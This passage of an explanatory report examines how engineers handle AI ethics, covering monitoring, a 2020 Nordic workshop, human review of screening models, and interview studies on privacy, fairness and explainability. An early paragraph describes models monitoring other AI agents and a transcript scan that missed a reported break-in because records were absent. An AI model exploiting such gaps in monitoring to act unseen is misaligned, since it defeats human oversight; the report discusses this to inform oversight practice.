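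Monitoring only helps if it records the right things. If one system serves both groups and the team tracks only overall precision, the team will see 69% and may be satisfied. To calculate precision for each group, the team has to know who belongs to which, and the company may not have that information or may be wary of collecting it. Wrong flags are also easier to discover than missed cases, because doctors examine the people the model flags. A patient the model misses goes home and may appear in the statistics years later or never. Similarly, a company using the hiring tool may not find out that it rejected a good applicant.

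A pilot can miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms 1 person in 100,000 and is piloted on 10,000 people, there is about a 90% chance that the pilot will show no cases. Other harms arise only at a larger scale. One employer's trial of a ranking tool, for example, can't shut an applicant out of the whole job market. The effects of feedback through retraining may also take several cycles to appear. Early users are often volunteers, who may differ from later users. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

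A monitoring tool can also reveal a problem without revealing its cause. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a tool that shows that an algorithm is recommending inappropriate content. The cause might be creators who have learned to game the algorithm, a failure to recognise some types of content, or moderators who can't do their job properly, and each would need a different fix.

AI agents often produce more records than people can read, so companies commonly use one model to check another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of these techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The checks can also fail simply because records are missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts missed a break-in from January 2026 because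 the search that collected the transcripts had left some out. Anthropic found the case in August, while gathering material for an outside reviewer.

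## Group discussions: what engineers said at a 2020 workshop on AI dilemmas

One of the fuller records of working engineers discussing their own part in looking for foreseeable harms comes from an online event on 3 and 4 September 2020. The Association of Nordic Engineers, which brings together Nordic engineering unions, organised it with the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu, IEEE and researchers at the University of Copenhagen. They called it a hackathon, although the participants were there to work on ethics rather than code.

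### Who took part and what they did

IEEE Region 8, the institute's branch for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, advertised the event as free and by invitation only. It wanted engineers and academics who worked with AI, and students specialising in it. The sessions ran over two mornings. Participants had to read a framing paper and hand in worksheets several days earlier, which presumably put off people with only a mild interest.

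IEEE had 25 places for its members, and people also came from the Nordic unions, but *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*, the organisers' account, doesn't give the total number of participants. The IEEE members came from the UK, Spain, Portugal, Russia and the US. Most participants were practitioners, some worked on policy or standards, and a few were academics. Several had helped with *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's guidance.

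The organisers call the participants a self-selected group who were already deeply interested in AI ethics. They argue that if even these people felt unsure how to handle ethical problems, the rest of the profession is probably anxious too. That is plausible, but other engineers could also be less anxious, since people who have read a lot about a problem tend to be more aware of what they don't know. Because the group was self-selected and nearly all European, its discussions can't show how common any worry is.

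Before the event, participants filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Most of those who answered knew of several sets of guidelines on AI ethics, but the organisers concluded that engineers weren't actively using many of them. The organisers give no percentages, but the finding is awkward for IEEE, which had published one of the best-known sets only the year before.

The participants then split into four groups, each with a real case. One group discussed a companion robot for healthcare, and another discussed software that tracks employees' productivity. The third group's case was a project, funded by the drug company Novo Nordisk, that collected health data to predict healthy ageing. The fourth discussed algorithms that predict school grades, including the one used for the UK's 2020 results. Each group defined the problem as an engineer would see it and worked out what responsibilities engineers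 had, and to whom. Participants could bring up their own work but didn't have to, because the organisers didn't want anyone to feel judged. This made it easier to speak, but it also meant much of the discussion was about systems other people had built.

In a second exercise, the groups imagined that everyone in the world used the product, which makes a team think about scale. They asked what the developers had overlooked, whose job it was to think of it, which principles might have prevented the oversight, and who should answer to whom if something went wrong.

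Finally, each group presented its conclusions, and a long joint discussion ended in a list of nine shared proposals. Minority views tend to get lost when a group has to agree on a list, and the published account rarely records who disagreed with whom. The organisers recorded and transcribed everything. All the participants wanted their names on their quotations, and those quoted approved their words before publication. The quotations are therefore reliable evidence of what these engineers would say in public, but probably a poorer guide to what goes wrong at work, since few people criticise their employer under their own name.

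### The three gaps, seen from an engineer's desk

The framing paper had asked participants to think about gaps between principles and practice, so they were likely to find some. The organisers supplied the three labels for these gaps (translation, implementation and accountability). The productivity tracker shows how the three gaps differ.

Suppose a company wants its tracker to respect employees' dignity. An engineer has to decide, for example, whether a toilet break counts as idle time, and she can't work that out from the word "dignity" alone. This is the translation gap, and she has to notice the question before she can answer it. Many participants found it hard to tell what counted as an ethical issue. Jordi Domingo-Pascual, who teaches engineering in Barcelona, blamed an education that includes no humanities or social science. Randy Soper, who often spoke for his group, said that engineers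 make "engineering choices in design" rather than ethical decisions, and that they need frameworks to bring those choices into line with their organisation's ethics. In the joint discussion, though, the engineers readily accepted that such choices can have ethical implications.

The gap hasn't closed since. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) cites a recent survey in which people particularly struggled to turn ethics requirements into design measures.

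Even if the team agrees that breaks don't count as idle time, it still has to build software that can tell the two apart. The obvious way is to monitor employees more closely, which is not much more dignified. The team has no proven method for solving this problem, which is an example of the implementation gap. Participants knew the ACM and IEEE codes of conduct but found them too vague to apply to a particular technology. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, addresses this complaint.

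The accountability gap appears if the tracker marks someone as idle by mistake and she loses her bonus, because she could blame the vendor, her employer or the engineer who set the threshold. Soper summarised his group's discussion as a series of questions about where liability lies, which responsibilities belong to individuals and how a company could reward people for taking them on. According to the organisers, a set of similar questions about engineers' obligations still had no satisfactory answers by the end of the event.

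### What worried the engineers

Participants repeatedly discussed documentation, explainability, responsibility and governance. The organisers treat these as linked, because people need documentation to explain a system, and need to be able to explain it before they can hold anyone to account for it.

Ordinary technical documentation describes what a system does. The participants also wanted a record of why someone made each choice and what setting the system was for. A robot designed for elderly people may be unsuitable for children, and a buyer can hardly know that unless somebody wrote it down. For the hiring tool, the record would include a paragraph on why the team chose "stayed two years" as its measure of merit, instead of just a column name in a table. Participants also saw that tight schedules don't leave enough time for good documentation, companies keep some of it secret, and some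 algorithms are too opaque to document fully.

The advice on documentation is dated because it assumes that the engineers who write the documents also made the main choices, or at least work with the people who did. This was mostly true in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. An engineer who now builds a hiring product on another company's language model can document her instructions and tests, but often can't document the training data.

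Erik Mowinckel, a participant, described a trade-off between systems that people can explain completely and systems that reach their goal by means nobody understands. He said that complete explainability would mean giving up machine learning. This is roughly right for large models but overstated in general, because a computer can learn a decision tree small enough to read. Mikael Anneroth of Ericsson Research thought that people mostly want to know why they got a particular response, which doesn't require the source code. Ansgar Koene, who worked at the consultancy EY and the University of Nottingham, wanted explanations to include the thinking of the people who decided what the algorithm should do. This is useful partly because it works even for an opaque model. A rejected job applicant may learn more from "we chose to reward people who stay two years" than from a list of the inputs that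 lowered her score.

The participants rejected the idea that an algorithm could be responsible for anything. "It's always people," said Javier Poveda Figueroa of the Catalan association for artificial intelligence. He meant mainly the managers who decide to use an algorithm, but he thought engineers also have a duty to have the right skills before they take such a job. *Listen to the Engineers* (2021), the Association of Nordic Engineers' statement accompanying the results, describes the participants as ready to take responsibility, but not alone.

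The engineers had several reasons for resisting sole responsibility for ethics. Engineers work in hierarchies that limit what they can decide, and many felt neither equipped nor empowered to take the wider view that others expected of them. Inger Annie Moe, a participant, said that these "are not questions that one person can give the right answer to". Participants wanted places to discuss ethics, but individually they didn't feel they had time for another responsibility.

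This complaint fits how companies organise the work, since the development team joins after others have made the big decisions. It could also be an excuse, as any profession would prefer to share the blame. The same complaint recurs in later research. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) quotes a practitioner who says that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". Several practitioners in that study described a kind of fatigue, often after colleagues had repeatedly dismissed fairness concerns as impractical or unprofitable. The study likewise recommends sharing the responsibility.

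When responsibility is shared, people may assume that someone else is taking it. Moe suspected that this happens in more hierarchical work cultures, but it can surely happen in a Nordic office too. That is why the participants stressed governance, meaning settled rules about who decides, who checks and where an engineer with doubts can go. They were most unsure about whom to approach. Some looked to their employers, and others wondered whether this was a job for trade unions.

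### Can a human expert correct the model?

For decisions that could seriously affect someone's life, the engineers were comfortable letting a person make the final decision. Mowinckel, who made the most detailed case for this, said that human experts rarely raise false alarms but miss some true cases, while machine learning catches nearly all the true cases but raises more false alarms. An expert who checks the model's results will therefore catch "exactly the kinds of errors" the model makes, and the team still benefits from its high sensitivity. The expert also becomes the person responsible, so nobody has to work out which of seven development teams was at fault.

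His premise is reasonable, at least for breast screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review that found AI generally more sensitive than radiologists and slightly less specific. A British study of about 116,000 mammograms, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found the same pattern for Google's system, which had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%.

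The conclusion doesn't follow, however. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and an expert has 80% and 97%. The expert sees only the cases the model flags, and the two make their errors independently. A true case now has to get past both of them:

joint sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%

joint specificity = 1 − (0.15 × 0.03) ≈ 99.6%

The expert does remove nearly all the false alarms, as Mowinckel expected. But the joint sensitivity is lower than the expert's own. Here is what happens with 1,000 scans, 100 of which show the disease:

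| Arrangement | True cases found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 80 | 27 |
| Model alone | 95 | 135 |
| Expert checks only the model's flags | 76 | 4 |
| Both see every scan, and either can raise a flag | 99 | 158 |

An expert in this position can remove flags but can't add any, so the result doesn't depend much on the assumption of independence. If she judges each scan as she would have alone, the pair will find between 75 and 80 of the 100 cases, however their errors overlap. She could find more cases by trusting the flags more, but she would have to confirm over 84% of the true cases she sees to beat her unaided score, and she would probably let more false alarms through.

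The arrangement may still be worthwhile. The expert reads 230 scans instead of 1,000, and 23 fewer healthy people get a false alarm, but four more cases are missed. That trade-off could be acceptable in a fraud investigation but not in cancer screening. The arrangement also does less for accountability than Mowinckel hoped. The expert wrongly dismissed 19 of the 24 missed cases and can answer for those, but she never saw the other five, and responsibility for them still lies somewhere among the seven teams.

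*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, half of whom were screened with AI support. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

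The way the Swedish clinics arranged the work matters more than the 80.5%, which isn't comparable with the 76% from an invented example. The model gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist read it or two. Radiologists read every scan, so they could find a cancer even in those the model had scored lowest. They could also see the scores and, on the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas, which could lead them to a cancer they would otherwise have missed. The model supplemented the radiologists' reading, whereas Mowinckel's arrangement would remove some scans from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the radiologists' reading workload still fell by 44%.

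A second human reader helps in much the same way. In the Danish records analysed in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%. Double reading, with arbitration when the readers disagreed, raised it to 73.9%, while specificity stayed at about 98%. Two readers who both see every case can therefore find more cancers without the many false alarms in the last row of the table, as long as someone settles their disagreements.

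The assumption of independent errors also overstates the expert's accuracy. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, and bad advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The studies were small or had weak designs, but they suggest that an expert will let through more of a model's false alarms than we would expect from the 99.6% figure.

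The engineers also knew that people are biased, often can't explain their own decisions, and are too slow to check everything a large system does. Companies may also give the reviewer's job to badly paid gig workers who lack the expertise that was the reason for having a reviewer. A recruiter who opens only the tool's top five CVs is in the same position as Mowinckel's expert. To get closer to the Swedish arrangement, she would have to read the low-scoring CVs as well, but the employer probably bought the tool to save her that work.

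### Remedies that get in each other's way

The participants wanted much more testing before release. Paul Knutson, from the student branch of a Norwegian engineering union, thought the tests should be public, because even a system's designers can't guarantee what it will do. This is hard to reconcile with another worry raised in the discussions, that too much openness helps people attack a system. Ali Hessami, a guest speaker from IEEE's ethics certification programme, considered testing inadequate for systems that keep changing and preferred real-time monitoring, though monitoring finds harms only after they have affected someone.

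Engineers are used to standards, so they asked for them for AI too, though they weren't yet sure how useful the new AI standards would be. They also discussed certifying people, products and whole companies. Certifying people appealed to them because machine-learning tools had become easy to use without understanding the assumptions behind them. Labelling a company "ethically aligned" was much more contentious, since a company can change its practices after it gets the label. IEEE was developing its own standards and certification programme at the time, and some participants had worked on its guidance, so it is hard to tell how much of this demand would have come from engineers without that connection.

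Many participants said that commercial concerns usually outweigh ethical ones in industry, and that companies would spend time on ethics only under pressure from government. But government inspectors need technical knowledge that goes out of date quickly, and the organisers noted that outside oversight also shifts the job of noticing new problems away from the company. Software could do some of the checking, but it would be worst at spotting unexpected problems, which are often the important ones in ethics.

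The sharpest conflict is between penalties and the no-blame culture that the engineers considered most important. In such a culture, engineers who mean no harm and actively discuss ethics would not be punished for their decisions. Koene's model was aviation, where he said people who cooperate with an accident investigation face no liability unless there is evidence of criminal neglect, so the whole industry learns from the mistake. In healthcare, people expect a lawsuit and keep quiet. Yet the participants also wanted penalties to make companies take ethics seriously, and even penalties for individuals where a practice was clearly unethical.

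The two are compatible in principle, because the law can fine a company while the company protects its staff. Airlines, for example, still compensate passengers after a crash even if the crew is protected when reporting mistakes. But a company that faces a fine has a reason to find an employee to blame, and to discourage the documentation the engineers asked for, since a note recording someone's doubts about a design could be used as evidence against the company.

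AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes. When a ranking tool wrongly rejects an applicant, there may never be an investigation unless somebody inside the company speaks up. This makes protecting people who report problems honestly more important in AI than in aviation. It also makes good intentions a weak test, because an engineer may mean no harm and still fail to ask how common a disease is among the people her model will screen. A sensible rule would require her to ask.

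Mikhail Takmakov's group suggested an independent body that engineers could consult when they can't raise a problem at work. Every group mentioned protection for whistleblowers. Teemu Viljamäki wanted the law to protect the jobs of people who speak up, and proposed an ethics officer within each company. Such an officer would know the product but would answer to the same management as the engineer. An outside adviser would be independent, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent the engineer from describing the problem. Unions offer a partial solution. The Danish engineers' union already gave members legal advice, and financial compensation if they lost their jobs after blowing the whistle. Unions were also among the workshop's organisers, and the published recommendations give them a large role.

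### Certainty and room for doubt

Engineers already know how to apply nearly all these remedies, such as writing documentation, running tests and following standards. Irina Shklovski and Carolina Némethy, who worked on the hackathon at Copenhagen, call them "nodes of certainty", familiar practices that engineers can adapt when they don't know how to proceed. They set out the idea in a research article that the Association of Nordic Engineers announced in January 2022. They found that engineers who were unsure how to recognise or handle an ethical issue looked for fixed responsibilities and ways to hold people to them.

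Shklovski and Némethy take that wish seriously but think it is only half of what ethics needs. Standards and checklists reflect what people understood when they wrote them, and technology and society change afterwards, so somebody has to be able to question the standards themselves. Shklovski and Némethy argue that ethics consists of this capacity to doubt accepted certainties. They borrow a term from the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin, usually translated as "unfinalizability", for the idea that ethical work is never finished.

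In the hiring tool, a node of certainty might be a test that the shortlist contains equal numbers of men and women. Room for doubt would be a regular meeting where anyone could ask whether equal numbers are still the right aim, or whether the managers' ratings the tool relies on were ever fair. Without such a meeting, the team will keep passing the test even after it has stopped making sense.

In *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020), AI researchers in training say they were used to looking for the best solution and measuring how close they had come, but found that ethical debates ended inconclusively. They settled on being "reasonable" rather than deciding that ethical problems have no answers. For them, being reasonable meant combining ethical instinct with the informed views of colleagues, cultural norms and an effort to reduce harm.

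Shklovski and Némethy ask for "just enough" space for doubt, but a product has to ship, and nobody has a way to measure how much is enough. A company could hold discussions indefinitely without changing anything. The argument also seems to need a rule for what happens when doubts outweigh the case for going ahead, and it doesn't supply one. If the people at the meeting can't change the test or delay a release, the discussion gives them little power over what the company builds.

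### Workshops about conflicts with employers

The hackathon's organisers mostly treated the engineers' problem as a shortage of guidance and support. For a smaller project, described in *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (2022), Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues held three workshops with 19 people who develop, use or assess AI, and asked what happens when participants' values clash with their employers' business interests. They had found little earlier research to build on. Of the 441 publications their database search returned after basic filtering, only 17 were relevant.

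The common tensions Ryan and colleagues discuss include unequal power, mistrust and a lack of transparency. Many of their proposals would fit the Nordic list, including ethics training, fair allocation of responsibility and trustworthy organisations that whistleblowers can turn to. They go further than the Nordic list on outside control, proposing external ethics audits, ombudsmen and a watchdog for AI ethics.

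The agreement between the two projects is some evidence, since different researchers ran them with different questions. It is weaker than it looks because both projects were small, relied on what people said in a group, and took place before generative AI changed the work. The difference in emphasis matters more for what a company should do. Better standards and training should help a good deal if engineers mainly lack guidance. But if their employer's interests are the obstacle, even excellent training will help engineers see the problem sooner without enabling them to fix it.

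## Interviews about design choices: the dilemmas engineers describe

Interviews are better than workshops at bringing out the reasons behind a technical decision, because an engineer can explain why she chose a dataset or model without colleagues in the room, and usually without her name in the published account. Researchers rely on them heavily. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

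An interview records only what engineers say about their work. They may misremember a decision, or give a better reason for it than the one they had at the time. Interviewers also look for people with something to say on the subject, so if 5 of 12 interviewees describe a problem, it doesn't follow that about 40% of engineers have it.

### What Finnish developers counted as harm in 2019

*Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) examines what happens to ethics in a project when nobody formally asks for it. It draws on interviews with eight people working on three healthcare prototypes in Finland: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool to help with diagnosis, and an indoor navigation tool.

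The developers considered only physical harm, and didn't think their systems could cause any. A data analyst on the marginalisation tool accepted that it might change how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to do something useless, but "no one is going to die because of it". Considering only physical harm leaves out most of what could go wrong with such a tool, including a school spending its support budget on the wrong pupils.

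The developers took errors in the code much more seriously than social effects. They felt professionally answerable for bugs and could describe how they prevented them. They could imagine social effects but had no method for analysing or addressing them. The diagnostic tool included a test for memory illness that people could take unsupervised, and its developers thought it was enough to stress that the system didn't make the formal diagnosis.

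Two of the three teams used other companies' components largely as black boxes. The marginalisation team understood its algorithms in depth and pursued transparency because it was a formal requirement. Three projects are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect of people who build to a specification.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, reports interviews with six people at five companies, from a small healthcare firm to a multinational vehicle maker. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. One, a chief technology officer, avoided the word "ethics" because people understand it differently and may therefore decide that it has nothing to do with their work. All five companies had concerns about transparency, but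 only three had clearly acted on them.

The healthcare developer in that study said regulation was so strict that his firm thought about ethics even less. The researchers concluded that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. His interview supports the first claim but seems to contradict the second. If his account is typical, the AI Act could make hiring tools safer while giving their engineers less reason to look for problems the Act doesn't mention.

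Both studies were small, and both left fairness out of their framework, so they shed little light on discrimination.

### Clients who decide without knowing the technology

For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022), Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 12 companies in Finland, most of them small or medium-sized. Ten of the 12 said their clients were strongly involved. The client brings the problem and the developers make suggestions, but the client decides, often without understanding what the technology can do.

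Developers can't be sure what an AI system will do until they have collected the data and tried a model on it. This creates a dilemma about when to involve users. One interviewee thought it "pretty pointless" to ask people what kind of chatbot they wanted before the team knew whether it could build one. Waiting saves everyone's time, but once the model works, the team has already decided what problem it solves and which data it is trained on.

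Eleven of the 12 interviewees said that user needs guide the design. Yet in 11 of the companies, users took no part in early testing, and three interviewees saw the client as the users' representative. Job applicants are even further removed from the design of a hiring tool, because its client is the employer and its user is the recruiter.

Five companies hid the AI from users in many contexts. Their reasons were fairly considerate: people don't want to read about how a system works, some fear AI, and others expect too much of it. But a person who doesn't know that AI produced a result can't object to its use.

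Many of the companies trained their systems on data from outside sources, and no interviewee mentioned testing those systems for bias. This is weak evidence that the companies didn't test, because the interviewers asked about development practices in general and an interviewee could have left testing out.

### When principles conflict

The fullest interview evidence on conflicts between principles comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Researchers there interviewed 21 of its scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. They published the results in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) and *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023). Each interviewee received the Australian government's eight principles for AI beforehand and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work.

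Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. The difference probably reflects the agency's projects more than its staff's values, since some interviewees worked on crop yields or threatened species, where it isn't obvious who could be treated unfairly. Twelve of the 21 interviewees led a team or group, so the results represent senior researchers better than junior engineers.

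**Privacy and accuracy.** These conflict because most ways of protecting the people in a dataset remove or blur information that a model could have learned from. One interviewee was concerned about differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can tell from a result whether a particular person's record was in the data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S. The technique guarantees that

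P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A standard way to release a count is to add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 at ε = 0.1. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so it hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 8 very unreliable.

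The interviewees discussed how this noise affects accuracy, but it can also ruin a fairness test. Suppose 40 disabled people apply through the hiring tool, which shortlists 8 of them (20%) and 30% of everyone else. At ε = 0.1, an analyst would see 8 give or take 14, and couldn't tell whether there was a problem. At ε = 1, the noise falls to 1.4 people, so she would see roughly 20% give or take 3.5 percentage points. But privacy would be weaker, because one person's record could make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Someone has to choose ε, and the loss of accuracy is greatest for small groups, which often need the test most.

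Engineers' attempts to remove bias can also make it impossible to test a model for fairness. In one study that Deng and colleagues review, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. Deleting that column leaves other fields that indicate sex, and the team needs the column to check whether the model treats men and women differently. The team could keep it for testing and withhold it from the model, but would then have to store and protect sensitive data that a privacy officer might prefer the team not to have.

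Some CSIRO teams avoided the problem by choosing data that raised no privacy concerns. One team checked by hand that nobody appeared in its images. One interviewee suggested federated learning for genetic data, in which each institution trains on its own records and shares only what the model has learned. The interviewee pointed out that engineers already split genomes across machines for speed, so privacy was partly a by-product.

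**Reliability and fairness.** One interviewee on medical projects deliberately restricted the data, for example to a single ethnic group, to make a signal easier to find. This can help because a study needs fewer people when they vary less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between treated and untreated patients, it needs roughly 16σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ measures how much individuals vary. If δ is 0.5, that is 64 people per group when σ is 1, and 144 if a more diverse sample raises σ to 1.5.

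When samples are expensive, a team may only be able to afford to study one group. The interviewee planned to check later whether the signal applied to other groups, but thought a loan system had to work the same way for everyone. The plan is sensible as long as somebody pays for the later check; otherwise, the model will be reliable for one group and untested on the rest.

**Accuracy and explainability.** Several interviewees had faced this choice, and one said that his or her team had sometimes picked the explainable model even though it performed slightly worse. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. The risk is 10% for most patients, including those who take a certain drug and those who have kidney disease, but it is 40% for patients with both. The simplest model to explain is one that adds a fixed number of points for each factor. If the four groups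 are the same size, the best such model starts at 2.5% and adds 15 points for the drug and 15 for the disease:

| Patient | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 2.5% |
| Drug only | 10% | 17.5% |
| Kidney disease only | 10% | 17.5% |
| Both | 40% | 32.5% |

A doctor can explain this model in one sentence, but it is wrong by 7.5 points for every patient. An engineer who knew about the combination could add it by hand and keep the model readable. With 30 factors, however, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. A complex model can find the combinations that matter, but then nobody can explain its predictions with a short list of reasons.

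The interviewees disagreed about how much explanations matter. At one project's first meeting with its stakeholders, the stakeholders wanted to see the patient risk profiles behind the scores, and nobody asked how accurate the algorithm was. Another interviewee thought people need explanations only until they know that a system works most of the time. That may be true for a user who sees hundreds of results, but it is much less convincing for a patient or job applicant, who sees only one.

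**Openness and secrecy.** Interviewees wanted to publish their code and data so that others could check the results. But cleaning up and maintaining code costs money, publishing it usually lowers its commercial value, and clients may insist on approving papers. One team settled this before the project started by telling the client that the agency judged its work partly on publications. Another interviewee suggested releasing synthetic data, artificial records with similar statistical properties to the real data.

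The Nordic engineers had worried that openness would help attackers. Those interviewed at CSIRO instead described a conflict between openness and commercial secrecy. Sanderson and colleagues doubt that keeping algorithms secret protects them well, and prefer to disclose security flaws and fix them. This works better for ordinary code than for a trained model, because some attacks on models don't depend on a flaw that a patch could remove. For example, models often make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so an outsider who can query a model may be able to tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

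Sanderson and colleagues report that in many of these cases the teams chose one principle over the others without bringing stakeholders together to weigh them. Teams also tended to check each risk separately, and often only once. A privacy review could therefore approve the noise in the hiring example without anyone noticing that the noise had made the fairness test useless.

Clients could also disregard design choices after delivery. One interviewee built a system around criteria agreed with the client, who then used different criteria and ignored the system's recommendations. The interviewee accepted the client's right to do so but didn't want the client to misrepresent how it had made its decisions. Interviewees disagreed about who was responsible after delivery. One thought the creators of a technology were as responsible as the people who decide how to use it, while another said that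 whether a system still works in ten years is "not under our control".

### How engineers interpret a principle

In *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency*, Ali, Zhu and colleagues study how engineers decide what a principle means for a design, a step that comes before these conflicts. The paper, presented to the American Society for Engineering Education in 2026, is a progress report on 12 interviews. Each engineer receives five principles and works through a case about an autonomous vehicle, then describes applying principles in a real project. The interviewer and engineer then review the account together to check that the interviewer has understood it.

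Asking engineers about particular decisions should produce better evidence than asking whether they value fairness. But an engineer who has just read five principles may describe an old decision using ideas that did not occur to her at the time. The one preliminary finding is that engineers think about ethics in terms of company policy, and several named internal rules as a main resource for doing so. If this finding is confirmed, a company that wants its engineers to consider job applicants should probably address applicants in its own policy, since engineers may never read the published principles.

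*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) questions the idea that principles exist first and engineers then succeed or fail at applying them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the two University of Bath researchers interviewed 14 people, including developers, researchers, police and charity staff, about AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to prevent exploitation, so indifference can't easily explain why they build such different systems.

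Privacy meant different things to different interviewees. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims, and assumed that an abuser could be watching the user's screen. Being traceable could put these users in danger, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't record internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee investigated trafficking on the dark web, where the aim was to trace people. This interviewee took privacy to mean keeping the collected data secure, and thought the seriousness of the crime justified collecting as much of it as possible.

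A third interviewee also built tools for police and border agencies but set a different limit. This developer saw the value of linking personal data but thought identifying individuals was far riskier, and accepted that the limit would make investigations less effective. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the developer's academic background may have helped. A single case can't establish that, but it shows that two people doing similar work can disagree about what it requires.

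Decisions that look technical can settle an ethical question. A team developing a screening tool for workers considered taking photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that photographs could do the workers too much harm. Unless the team wrote down its reasons, an auditor who later found no photographs in the database could not tell that anyone had considered including them.

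According to Do-Ngoc and Carmel, a concern can get lost at four points. People may not notice it, may decide that something else matters more, may be unable to act or leave the matter to someone else, or may build a safeguard that is too narrow or doesn't last. When the interviewers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, one investigator answered, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Ethics training might help in that case, but it would do little for the dark-web investigator, who had thought about privacy and reached a conclusion that others reject.

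This seems right, though it splits the gap between principle and practice into several smaller gaps more than it closes it. The chatbot's exit button is still a fairly straightforward case of someone turning a concern for safety into a feature. Fourteen interviews can show that all four kinds of loss occur, but not which is most common. The researchers also didn't interview trafficking survivors or watch the systems in use, so there is no evidence on whether the button protects anyone.

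### Fairness when a system can write anything

A ranking tool either shortlists an applicant or doesn't, so engineers can count its results, even if they have to choose between equal error rates and equal precision across groups. A generative model has far more possible outputs. If it picks from 50,000 words and word fragments at each step, there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 steps. Most are nonsense, but the team can test only a tiny share of the rest.

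Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when so many outputs are possible and it is unclear which groups the system might affect. People in non-technical roles, such as user researchers and policy officers, found generative systems more opaque than earlier ones. The studies behind these findings date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have changed greatly since, but the difficulty of defining fairness doesn't depend on how good the model is.

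Suppose the hiring product now also writes a summary of each applicant for the recruiter. The summaries for men and women might be equally long and equally positive, but describe the men as brilliant and the women as reliable. To find this difference, an engineer has to decide in advance to compare the kinds of praise. If she tests 20 types of job and 10 groups of applicants, with 50 summaries for each combination, she will have 10,000 summaries that someone has to judge. She could use a second model to judge them, but then that model's judgments become the standard for fair praise.

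For some requests, it isn't clear what the right answer is. If someone asks for pictures of nurses, the model could show as many men as women, or match the workforce, in which most nurses are women. Showing equal numbers misrepresents the profession, while matching the workforce repeats the pattern that discourages men from joining it. Both choices are defensible, and a user who asks for a single picture can't tell which one the engineers made.

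For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries. She found that they recognised fairness as an issue but handled it inconsistently and often gave it low priority. She recommends that teams agree with stakeholders on a definition and a measure suited to each use. That is feasible for a tool that writes applicant summaries but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developers don't know all its uses.

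### Building on another company's model

The Finnish teams that used black-box components in 2019 could describe the rest of their systems in detail. When a team builds on a large language model, the part it can't inspect may perform most of the system's functions. Deng and colleagues note that designers find it hard to make such products transparent because they themselves don't understand the model's capabilities.

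Interview evidence from 2026 on this dilemma is thin, but the anti-trafficking study includes an example. One interviewee warned that a charity that asks ChatGPT about a survivor may be giving away the survivor's data. Small charities and safe houses hold some of the most sensitive information in the field and often have the least money and technical knowledge to protect it. The chatbot's developers could leave out user accounts, but they couldn't control what an outside company did with the data it received, so they relied on contracts that limited how long the company could keep it.

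A contract is a weaker safeguard than a design feature. The team can check that its own software doesn't store internet addresses, but it has to trust the outside company's promise or pay for an audit. If it ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the conversations would never leave the organisation, but it would have to secure those computers itself. The same interviewee said some charities emailed spreadsheets of survivors' data without safeguards, and a charity like that may be worse at security than the outside company.

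### Answering for code that an AI wrote

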